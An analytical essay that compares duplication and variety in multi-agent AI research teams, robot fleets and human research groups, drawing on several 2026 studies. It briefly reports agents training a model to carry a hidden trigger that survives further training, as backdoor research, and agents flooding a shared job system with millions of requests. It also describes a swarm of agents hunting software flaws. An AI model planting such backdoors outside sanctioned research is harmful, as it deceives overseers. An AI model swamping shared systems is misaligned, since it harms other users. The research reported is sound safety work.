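Each term is an accuracy on test examples, and the ceiling is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. In a made-up example, if the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the dataset that the agents used, which concerned preferences between chat replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23.

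Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to use. Each agent in the directed team also received a different starting direction, while the undirected team received none. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the directions were deliberately vague. For example, one agent's prompt suggested using tools for examining a model's internals, and another's suggested reweighting the training data.

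The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The undirected team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, which Anthropic puts at almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69.

To track variety, Claude sorted each proposed idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation or data filtering. At every step, Wen's team computed the Shannon entropy of the families in which the agents were working:

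H = −(p1 log2 p1 + … + p11 log2 p11)

Here p1 to p11 are the shares of agents in each family. The entropy for nine agents is 3.17 bits if each works in a different family and zero if they all work in the same one. If five agents work on self-training and two on each of two other families, the entropy is 1.44 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 equally popular families. The undirected agents soon concentrated in a few families, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

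The measure is taken at separate moments, so a team that moved through all eleven families together, one family at a time, would score zero throughout, even though its pooled record would end up quite varied.

Variety could well have mattered on this problem, because different approaches scored very differently. A method that looked for a "truth direction" inside the student and then refined its weights by random trial reached 0.93. One that modelled the teacher's errors statistically reached 0.78, and one that began training on the teacher's most confident labels reached 0.68. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful approaches to fail. If nobody can predict which family of methods will do best, a team that commits to one early will often choose the wrong one.

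The evidence is thin, however, because there was only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read one another's posts, so they are not independent trials, and one lucky discovery can improve the whole team's results. The published confidence bands for entropy come from resampling the agents within each team, so they don't measure how differently a second undirected team might have behaved. The directions might also have helped as hints even if every agent had received the same one. A third team, with the same direction for all nine agents, would have helped to separate the effect of hints from the effect of different directions.

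Vague directions worked better than detailed ones. In less formal development runs, agents made much less progress when Wen's team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and further sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Agents also committed to many ideas that turned out not to work. Selecting the most dissimilar ideas, as DivInit did with search queries, might have helped with the skew but not with the ideas that failed.

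Agents did best when the system copied all findings into every agent's workspace. When they had to query a database instead, they found only what they already knew to look for.

The success on chat replies carried over only partly. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best had 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. The researchers also tried the statistical model of the teacher's errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. They tested only one idea and read the model's preferences very simply, so this doesn't rule out the other methods. But the agents tended to exploit features of their particular models and data, and a more varied team has more chances to find such features as well as better methods.

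### Teams with five different starting ideas

In a later trial with more runs, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train faults such as deception out of small models. A run produced roughly 150 attempts, each of which took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents posted their scores and code to a shared forum and leaderboard.

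The researchers compared three kinds of team on one fault, giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training, with seven runs of each kind. The first kind had no starting idea. In the second, all five agents started from the same idea from a human researcher, and in the third, each agent started from a different one.

Teams with different ideas were more varied at first. The entropy of their attempts across eight families of methods began at 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to making 92% of attempts in one family and the rest in another. Their scores were similar throughout, and the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

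This counts against the claim that different starting points are enough to improve a team's results. It is weaker evidence about the effects of lasting variety, because no team in the comparison stayed varied for long.

The same narrowing occurred across the wider study, which covered ten faults and 1,601 proposed methods. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used a technique that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents converged on methods favoured in the research literature. The set-up probably encouraged this, since all the agents in a run read the same survey of earlier work. On two of the ten faults, however, the agents switched to a different training technique about halfway through, once it performed better.

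Chen and colleagues found that teams typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and suggest that the exploratory phase is the productive one. The timing alone can't show this, because progress slows in any search that keeps only its best result. Suppose a team made 150 independent attempts that were equally varied throughout. The nth attempt would set a new record with probability 1/n, so the team could expect about 5.6 records in total, with 4.2 of them in the first quarter.

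In two further runs, the researchers forced agents away from their usual methods by letting them train a method only if an AI judge with web search rated it surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% without the rule. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without the rule. In separate conversational tests, the unusual method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Because there was only one run per fault, these results mainly show that agents can find good unusual methods when they have to.

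Chen's team also removed the forum from one sycophancy run, so the five agents couldn't see one another's results. The share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that, so the drop is weak evidence that sharing helped. The comparison also didn't measure whether isolated agents stayed more varied.

### A swarm of 45 agents looking for software flaws

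In these research trials, identical instructions did not prevent convergence. A trial in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) seems to be a counterexample. The company gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new.

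The company compared the swarm with independent agents that it had assigned to particular sections of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the assigned agents found 21. That is almost 13 times as many, but the swarm used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories, which hold the main code and where the assigned agents had to stay.

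| | Swarm | Assigned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core directories | about 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the swarm is ahead by a factor of 1.5, though Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. This figure counts all the swarm's tokens, including those it spent outside the core code, so it may understate the swarm's yield within it. But the comparison rests on one run of each method, and one of them found only 21 flaws. Most of the swarm's advantage came from working longer and searching in more places, which a developer could also have arranged by assigning more agents to more code.

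Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, and only 12 flaws were on both lists. But the assigned agents found just 21 flaws, so the swarm had found more than half of theirs. The assigned agents used 6.5 million tokens and added nine flaws to the swarm's total. At the swarm's roughly constant rate of discovery, another 6.5 million tokens of its own work would have added about 64.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of core flaws. The assigned agents found 21 core flaws, including 12 of the swarm's 133 or so, which is 9%. If they found the same share of all core flaws, the core code contained about 21/0.09, or 233. Both searches probably favoured the easier flaws, so the true number is probably higher. There were therefore enough flaws for 45 agents to keep finding new ones without much repetition.

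### How the swarm came to specialise

Anthropic reports that agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, even though they had the same prompts. It doesn't say how this happened, but the set-up suggests a likely explanation.

Chance differences in what the agents wrote would have led some of them to open different files in the first few minutes. After an hour, one agent might have read a lot of image-decoding code and written a program to test it, while another had done the same for network code. Each would then have a reason to continue, because it could find more flaws of its own type with less work than a newcomer. The forum would also have encouraged agents to work on different code, because only new flaws counted and a posted flaw was no longer worth looking for.

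In this account, an agent's context (everything it has read and written so far) plays the same role as a seed in seed sampling. The designer doesn't have to supply the context, but the task has to offer enough different things to read.

### When copies make the same choice

Other trials in the same report show that copies can agree strongly while their contexts are still alike. Thirty agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them named a branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of all pairs of agents therefore chose the same name, out of an almost unlimited set. Agents picking names at random would agree this often only if they had fewer than three to choose from.

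In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, researchers asked a swarm to work together, with each agent creating something impressive. Over half the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

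Sometimes the agreement itself caused the failure. When agents had to submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This approach might have worked for a single agent, but it failed when all of them used it.

None of these examples has a human comparison group, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Still, the branch name and the story title didn't affect quality, so one option being best can't explain the agreement.

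Whole teams can also repeat themselves. In 2026 researchers reran two projects on which small teams of Claude agents had worked in parallel. In the first, the agents had to give a model a hidden trigger that would survive further training. They passed the official test immediately and then built harder tests. A second team, with one agent fewer, did the same and tried equivalent strategies. In the other project, the agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. In both runs, agents examined the same evaluation software, worked out what share of its code changes Claude had written, and made this their main evidence. Nobody had suggested this approach, and the two teams ran on different Claude models. Two reruns are a small sample, but they suggest that starting the same team again may add less than a developer would hope.

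Agents that begin with different information can still settle on an answer before they have pooled what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, did so in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%.

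### Why identical prompts had opposite effects

The undirected researchers and the flaw-finding swarm both had identical prompts and a forum, yet one team's agents converged on similar work while the other's spread out. The trials differ in whether an agent could still earn credit for the same kind of work as another agent's.

| Trial | Starting instructions | Credit for similar work | What the agents did |
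|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected researchers | Same | Yes | Crowded into a few families |
| Directed researchers | Different | Yes | Stayed spread out |
| Researchers with five human ideas | Different | Yes | Converged within about 20 attempts |
| Impressive projects | Same | Yes | Over half chose one of two kinds |
| Flaw-finding swarm | Same | Only for a new flaw | Specialised |

Seeing that another agent is already doing something doesn't give an agent a reason to do something different. The agents with the impressive projects could communicate and still duplicated one another, and the undirected researchers could read everything on their forum. The branch names do fit the possible explanation that visible claims on work keep agents apart, since all 30 agents chose at the same moment, before any of them had claimed anything.

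The number of separate targets explains more. A research team's result is the score of its single best method, so it often makes sense for each agent to copy the leader and add a small improvement, which the forum makes easier. The swarm's result was the number of distinct flaws it found, so copying another agent's flaw added nothing. Its forum therefore steered agents away from what others had already found, rather than toward it as a leaderboard does.

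The type of task probably matters too. The model's training data already covers which methods are popular for a research problem, so every copy favours the same ones. To find the flaws in a particular program, however, a copy has to read the code, and different code leads to different next steps. The 15 projects gave the swarm situational variety that the research teams lacked, since each team worked on one problem with the same data.

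Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game together. Some prompts told agents only to form teams, some listed the kinds of team to form, and some put one agent in charge. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were poor. Agents running on two of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Dividing the work this way didn't give them a better idea of what makes a game good.

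The directed researchers remain an exception, because they kept pursuing different approaches on a task where copying helped. Their directions may have lasted because they were vague. An agent can try a specific idea, see it fall behind and drop it after a few attempts, which the instructions to Chen's agents explicitly allowed. A suggestion to look at the model's internals is much harder to exhaust. The one directed team may also have been lucky, or the newer model in Chen's trial may find good methods without help.

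The clash may also be smaller than it looks, because Wen's team measured entropy, while the report on the swarm describes specialisation without measuring it. The 45 agents could have divided up the code and the types of flaw but still reasoned in much the same way, which would leave them with few of the effective channels that Yang and colleagues count. The swarm missed nine flaws that the assigned agents found, and a shared blind spot is one possible reason.

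An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the research problem and identical prompts but changing what earns credit. If the number of separate targets is what matters, agents that earn credit only for a method unlike any on the forum should spread out without directions. Chen's test with the novelty judge comes close, but the judge compared each method with the published literature, so all the agents could have satisfied it with the same unusual idea.

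## Measurements from robot fleets

Unlike copies of a language model, robots running the same policy can't start from exactly the same situation, because each has its own joints, cameras and surroundings. A fleet therefore encounters some variety of situations without anyone planning it. It is harder to tell how much this variety is worth compared with having more records.

### Ninety-six robots with one policy

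In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots, with one shared policy for each task. Some of the team work for AgiBot, which makes the robots. The five tasks were putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool with a screwdriver, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes.

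People first taught each policy through demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only supervised the robots, reset the tables and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Learning then worked as follows:

1. Successful attempts from every robot go into a shared memory, where new ones push out the oldest.
2. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end.
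3. It searches the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions, and keeps the ten closest matches.
4. It extends each match by a second in both directions and makes the learner practise those actions more often.
5. The learner trains the policy to imitate the actions it draws from the memory, and the robots receive the new version.

Failed actions never serve as examples. If a robot lets the lid of the phone box topple over, the system uses that failure to retrieve clips in which the lid went on properly, most of which other robots may have recorded.

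| Task | Robots in training | Success of starting policy | Success after fleet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Each percentage comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the policies had learned more than the quirks of particular machines. But the test robots were the same model as the training robots, which all worked at one site, so the results provide little evidence of how the policies would perform in a different building.

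### Choosing which successes to practise

Searching for matching successes is a way to select fleet data, and Yu's team tested it separately on phone packing with 16 robots. With the search, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials. When the learner instead drew successes uniformly from the memory, the policy succeeded in 64.2% of trials, less often than the starting policy.

The team uses a simple model to explain why some successes are worth more than others. Suppose a task consists of independent stages, and let φ be the chance that the policy fails at a given stage. Imitating a success at that stage changes the policy in proportion to φ, because a policy learns little from an action that it would almost certainly have taken anyway. The same change in the policy also raises the success rate of the whole task, J, in proportion to φ. The value of one recorded success is therefore proportional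 to

J × φ^2

A success at a stage that fails 20% of the time is worth 16 times as much as one at a stage that fails 5% of the time. Every successful attempt contains every stage, so a learner that samples records uniformly trains mostly on steps the policy already does well. Records of those steps are nearly redundant for this learner, even if no two look alike.

The model predicts that uniform practice should still improve the policy a little, but in the experiment uniform practice made the policy worse. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Success fell from 86.7% to 70.8% when the program kept 80% of every action's old priority after each search instead of the usual 88%. Yu and colleagues report one policy for each setting, so some of the 22.5-point advantage may come from tuning or from chance differences between training runs.

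### Larger fleets also had more data

The team trained policies for phone packing with six sizes of fleet:

| Robots | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

The last step, from six failures to two, could easily be chance, but the overall trend is clear. The cause is unclear because each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets made more attempts. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, or about 102 each. At that rate, 16 robots would have made about 1,640. The shared memory also grew with the fleet. Under the team's listed settings, it had room for about 25 phone-packing attempts per robot, or 400 for the smaller fleet and 2,400 for the larger one. The larger fleet could have done better because its robots differed, because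 it had six times as many records, or both.

A test that holds the amount of data fixed would separate these explanations. All 96 robots could run the starting policy without updates. One learner would then train on 1,640 attempts from 16 of the robots, about 102 from each, and another on 1,640 attempts from all 96, about 17 from each. Both would train for the same number of steps, and the team would test them on robots outside the 96. If the second learner did better, the additional robots must have supplied something that more attempts by the first 16 could not. Repeating the test with other groups of 16 would show how much the result depends on which robots are chosen.

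Yu's paper has no such test, but Punamiya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one with human demonstrations in *EgoVerse*, a collection of first-person video for training robots. They divided a fixed two hours of recording among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, so that each person's share fell from 120 minutes to 7.5, and tested the results on a seventeenth person. In a second series they also varied the number of scenes, and concluded that scenes and demonstrators both matter, to a degree that depends on the task.

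The small fleets in Yu's experiment offer weaker evidence. After training, the smallest fleet performed worse than its starting policy on all five tasks, by only two or three trials for the flowers and the T-shirt, but by 20 percentage points for the charger and 28 for phone packing. A similar drop occurred in the earlier stage of training, when people were still correcting the robots. Corrections on a single robot lowered success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%, while corrections on four robots raised it to 80%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. That is plausible, but a policy can also overfit because it has too few records, whatever their source.

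Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*, trained fleets of one, two and four robots for up to three hours. Larger fleets learned faster and reached higher success, which the team attributes to more diverse experience. The speed-up was roughly proportional to the number of robots, so four robots needed about as many total robot-hours to reach a target as one robot did. At roughly equal data, then, there was little redundancy but no obvious benefit from variety. Variety may explain the higher final success, though by the end the four robots could have collected four times as much experience as one.

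### More places or more demonstrations

Experiments that vary the number of places and the amount of data separately give a much clearer answer. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations from people using hand-held grippers. In the main experiment, people performed two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They did each task in 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and gave up to 120 demonstrations per environment. The team trained policies on 1 to 32 of these environment-object pairs, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations, and tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects.

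Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400 in total with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. With 8 pairs, more than half of the demonstrations the team collected added almost nothing. Adding pairs continued to help. When the team varied only the environments and held the total number of demonstrations constant, adding environments still helped, so the gain can't come from having more demonstrations.

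The team then chose two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, which took four people one afternoon. In new environments, the policies for these tasks succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials, and the policies for the two original tasks succeeded in 85% and 92.5%.

The formula for effective sample size gives a rough idea of why a plateau occurs. Suppose two demonstrations from the same place have a correlation of 0.1 and those from different places have none. Then 1,600 demonstrations are equivalent to about 271 independent ones if they come from 32 places, and about 77 if they come from eight. Even with unlimited demonstrations, 32 places would provide the equivalent of at most 320 independent ones, so 50 per place already provide 85% of that maximum. The correlation is invented, and imitating actions isn't the same as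 estimating an average, but Lin and colleagues observed the same pattern.

Lin's team tested each policy on a narrow task. Black and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, studied the same question with a general-purpose household robot, which they tested only in homes that were not in its training data. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), Black's team varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct samples fixed, and performance in new homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. Amirian's team works for a company that collects diverse video for robot training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its account agrees with Lin's experiment.

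### Sidewalk robots in 35 countries

*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata et al., 2026) extends the comparison to a fleet already spread around the world. It uses recordings from small sidewalk robots that members of the public drive over the internet as a game. Each robot stays near its home base, so the recordings form clusters, with many trips along roughly the same route by different drivers on different days. The team started with about 8,000 hours and removed stretches in which a robot stood still or a sensor reading was missing, leaving 4,565 hours from 161 locations.

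Researchers trained policies on subsets of the data that varied in the number of locations and the amount of data from each, then tested the policies on robots over 125 kilometres in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. Adding more data from the same locations stopped helping very early. Each doubling of the number of locations reduced navigation failures by about 15% across the range tested.

The gain is dependable but slow. Each doubling of locations cuts failures by 15%, so halving failures takes about 19 times as many locations. A company with robots in 160 locations would need to reach about 3,000.

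In this fleet, data from the place where a robot would work also helped when added to data from elsewhere, but was a poor substitute for it. A policy trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations needed 0.86 interventions per 100 metres in the test locations. Adding 25 hours from each of the four test locations, about 3% more data, lowered this to 0.67. Policies trained only on the 25 local hours needed 1.86 and tended to repeat the training route whatever goal they received.

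The pattern also appears when researchers vary tasks instead of places. *RynnValue* (2026) describes a model that estimates how far a robot is from completing its task. At similar total numbers of recordings, adding tasks reduced the model's error across the whole range tested, while adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping. The model evaluates robots instead of controlling them, so the result is only indirect evidence about control policies.

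### Variety that did not help

Amirian and colleagues also list contrary results. In work by Long and colleagues (2026), robots learned partly from first-person video of people's daily lives. With the number of clips fixed at 200,000, more diverse scenes, objects or interactions brought no consistent gain. Selecting clips by quality helped. Robots trained with all 3,976 hours of raw video did slightly worse than those trained on robot data alone, while robots trained with only the 975 hours that had a steady camera and visible hands did slightly better. The differences were only one or two percentage points.

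Differences between demonstrators can be harmful too. In a 2021 study that Amirian's team cites, a robot learned less from 300 demonstrations by six people of varying skill than from 200 by one experienced person. If people handle the same situation differently, a learner that imitates them gets conflicting instructions, and some of them may be worse at the task. When six people operated Yu and colleagues' robots by remote control, success at packing phones ranged from 5 to 19 out of 20.

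The variety that helped in Lin's experiment was situational and came from new places. Several people demonstrating one task in one place add behavioural variety instead, which a learner can benefit from only if it can tell good behaviour from bad. Yu's labels of success and failure provide one way to do this.

### What bodies and places add

Nominally identical robots can perform very differently. The 96 robots were all the same model, did the same task at the same site and received the same policy, with small delays between updates. Yet robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. A typical attempt lasted 0.6 minutes on one robot and 4.2 minutes on another. The paper doesn't identify the causes, but calibration, wear, lighting and the way people reset the table are all likely candidates. Identical simulators have none of these differences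 unless somebody thinks to add them.

Physical robots also fall out of step on their own, whereas in simulators a designer may have to stagger the restarts to get this effect. During the main run, 22 of the 96 robots had faults, including trouble with joints, batteries and sensors, and on average only 65 were moving at any moment. When Yu's team replayed the day's timings with the robots forced to wait for one another, the fleet completed only 33% as many attempts.

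Some differences between robots are useless to the rest of the fleet. Several of the sidewalk robots had faulty magnetometers that gave wrong headings, which made their records different from the others without helping a policy learn anything about streets.

The rule for keeping records can also remove useful variety. Yu's learner imitates only successes, so robots 3 and 4 contribute far more examples per attempt than robots 6 and 7. The memory therefore has the fewest examples of the conditions that make a task difficult. Searching after failures partly corrects this, since a robot that often fails triggers many searches. But the closest matches may come from better-calibrated robots, whose movements might not work on the robot that failed.

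None of these fleets needed to make its robots behave differently on purpose. Different tables and slightly different joints gave Yu's fleet many versions of the same problem, but people first supplied the actions that solved it. After ordinary demonstrations, the phone-packing policy succeeded in only 1.7% of trials, and human corrections were needed to raise this to 79.2%. At 1.7%, the 1,640 attempts of a 16-robot fleet would have yielded about 27 successes to imitate.

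## Evidence from human groups on duplicated effort and fast sharing

The robots in these fleets differed without anyone planning it. People who work together differ much more, but researchers still often duplicate one another's work, and groups often settle on one idea too early. Economists have studied duplicated research as part of growth theory. Sociologists, philosophers and psychologists have used simulations and laboratory groups to study how groups settle too early.

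### The duplication exponent

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which growth depends on new ideas, and new ideas depend on the number of researchers. Its central equation is

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures duplication, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. It occurs, for example, when several firms run parallel research programmes to win the same patent.

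With λ = 0.75, ten times as many researchers do 5.6 times as much effective research (10^0.75). The table shows the same calculation for other exponents and larger increases.

| Exponent λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 31,600 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Using an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of less than two for a tenfold increase, but by a factor of 32 for a millionfold increase.

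### Why growth data don't settle its size

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, traces long-run growth to two factors multiplied together: how fast research effort grows, and how strongly returns increase with scale. This makes λ hard to measure. In the equation above, the stock of ideas can grow at a steady rate only if

growth rate of ideas = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of research effort

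Economists can therefore estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from long-run data, but not λ itself. Suppose that research effort grows by 4% a year and the stock of ideas by 1%. These rates fit λ = 0.75 and φ = −2, which means moderate duplication and ideas that get much harder to find. They fit λ = 0.25 and φ = 0 equally well, which means severe duplication and no change in difficulty. If the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, research would at first go 5.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times as fast in the second.

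This problem is extreme for forecasts of automated AI research, which have to estimate what happens when a company adds a very large number of copies within a short time. Economic history contains no such event, so an exponent for copies of one system is a judgement, and an estimate from human researchers could be too high or too low. Human researchers duplicate work partly because rivals keep secrets, whereas a single company can tell its copies what the others are doing. A country that trains many more researchers may also have to recruit less able ones, which would lower the measured exponent, but copies are all equally able. On the other hand, copies of one model tend to think of the same ideas first, so they may duplicate more work.

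### When no single exponent fits

In the theorems on parallel search, the exponent depends on the problem and on how often the searchers communicate. In the bandit problem, players who communicate only at the end have a speed-up of about the square root of their number, an exponent of 0.5. Players who communicate three times along the way have an exponent of 0.75. Uncoordinated searchers who open random boxes waste at least half of their effort, but the wasted share doesn't grow with the group, so for large groups their exponent is close to 1.

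Shared errors instead make the exponent fall as the population grows. The next table uses the formula for effective sample size with a correlation of 0.01 between copies.

| Increase in copies | Increase in effective number | Exponent over this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 9.2 | 0.96 |
| 10 to 100 | 9.2 to 50 | 0.74 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 50 to 91 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 91 to 99 | 0.04 |

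A developer who compared 10 copies with 100 would find an exponent close to 0.75. Extrapolating from that, they would expect a million copies to be worth about 45,000 independent ones, but the formula gives 100. Research covers many questions, so it shouldn't have as hard a ceiling as a single average. But the example shows why an exponent measured on small teams is weak evidence about very large ones.

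### Copying the leader on a rugged landscape

Telling researchers about one another's results reduces duplication, but it can also lead them all to the same idea. Lazer and Friedman studied this in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* with a simulation in which agents look for the best solution to a problem and can see their neighbours' solutions. Each solution is a list of yes-or-no choices with a score. If a neighbour has a better solution, the agent copies it. Otherwise, the agent changes one of its own choices at random and keeps the change if its score rises.

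If each choice affects the score independently, this method always reaches the best solution eventually. In a complex problem, the choices interact. Suppose two changes to a machine would together raise its score from 5 to 8, but either one alone would lower it to 3 or 4. An agent that tries one change at a time rejects both and stays at 5. Researchers call a solution like this a local peak, and a problem with many local peaks a rugged landscape.

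Lazer and Friedman found that on complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run. Having agents look at their neighbours' solutions more often had the same effect. If 100 agents can all see one another, the best current solution can spread to the whole group in one round. If they stand in a ring and see only the agents on either side, it takes 50 rounds to reach the far side. Meanwhile, the agents there can improve their own solutions, which may eventually surpass it.

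The simulated agents only copy or make small changes, so their network can never help them think of ideas. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) reports a consequence of this limit in its own simulations, where the best solution 16 agents found to a complex problem was worse when they only copied one another than when they worked alone. Copying did raise the group's average. Fast copying is therefore a bigger risk for a company that needs one good design than for one that needs every agent to do adequately.

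### Zollman's scientists

Philosophers of science found a similar effect in a problem with noisy results. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model from two economists in which scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They learn from their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A scientist who comes to believe the new treatment is worse stops testing it, and so produces no more evidence about it.

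Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, though it also takes longer to reach agreement. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old treatment works 50% of the time and a new one 51%, and ten scientists each test the new one on 1,000 patients. Each scientist has about a 25% chance of seeing a success rate below 50%. If they pool their results immediately, the combined rate has only a 2% chance of falling below 50%, but if it does, all ten drop the better treatment and nobody corrects the mistake. If they keep their results to themselves, two or three of them will probably drop it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in a million. Somebody will almost always keep testing the new treatment, and the others can learn from those results later.

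Scientists have to share their results eventually, or those who were misled stay misled. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) showed that a community can stay divided long enough to find the truth if information travels slowly or if its members start with extreme beliefs. When both conditions hold, the community stays divided and never converges on the truth. He concluded that communities should aim for transient diversity, which lasts for a while and then disappears.

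Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication through sparse networks helps only under some settings of the model, mainly when learning is difficult because the treatments are nearly equal and the scientists have little data. In the example above, if the new treatment worked 60% of the time, results from 1,000 patients would mislead almost no scientist, so delaying the exchange would only waste time. The benefit of transient diversity is more consistent across models than the benefit of any particular method of producing it.

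So fast sharing is most dangerous for a fleet when copies stop testing an option after a few poor results. It is much less dangerous if some copies keep trying every option, as the random choices in Ape-X and Agent57 ensure.

### Laboratory groups that favoured full connection

Experiments with people give mixed results. In the largest set covered here, *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the position with the highest reward and could see what their neighbours in a network had found. Groups that shared did better on average than people who searched alone, because good solutions spread. Well-connected networks also did better than poorly connected ones, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map with features that were supposed to favour poor connections.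 They explain this partly by the network's influence on how individuals chose between exploring and copying.

An earlier paper, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), found in a series of experiments that the best network depends on the problem. Participants guessed numbers and saw their network neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups tended to converge on similar guesses even when another answer was equally good. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less.

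In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested more realistic work by having data scientists compete to build better statistical models. Competitors adopted a colleague's solution only if it was better than their own. Brackbill and Centola ran eight pairs of competitions, with teams of 10 or 20. In each pair, one team had an efficient network, and in the other each person saw the work of only four neighbours in a ring. The ring team did better in every pair. If the networks made no difference, one type of network or the other would win all eight pairs less than 1% of the time.

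### Two paths that a group has to combine

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built a task in which a group needs variety to succeed. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked each student to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients in each of 72 trials. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations produced a new ingredient, one opening path A and the other path B. Each path led to better ingredients, but after the third discovery on a path, a student could go further only by combining it with the third discovery on the other path.

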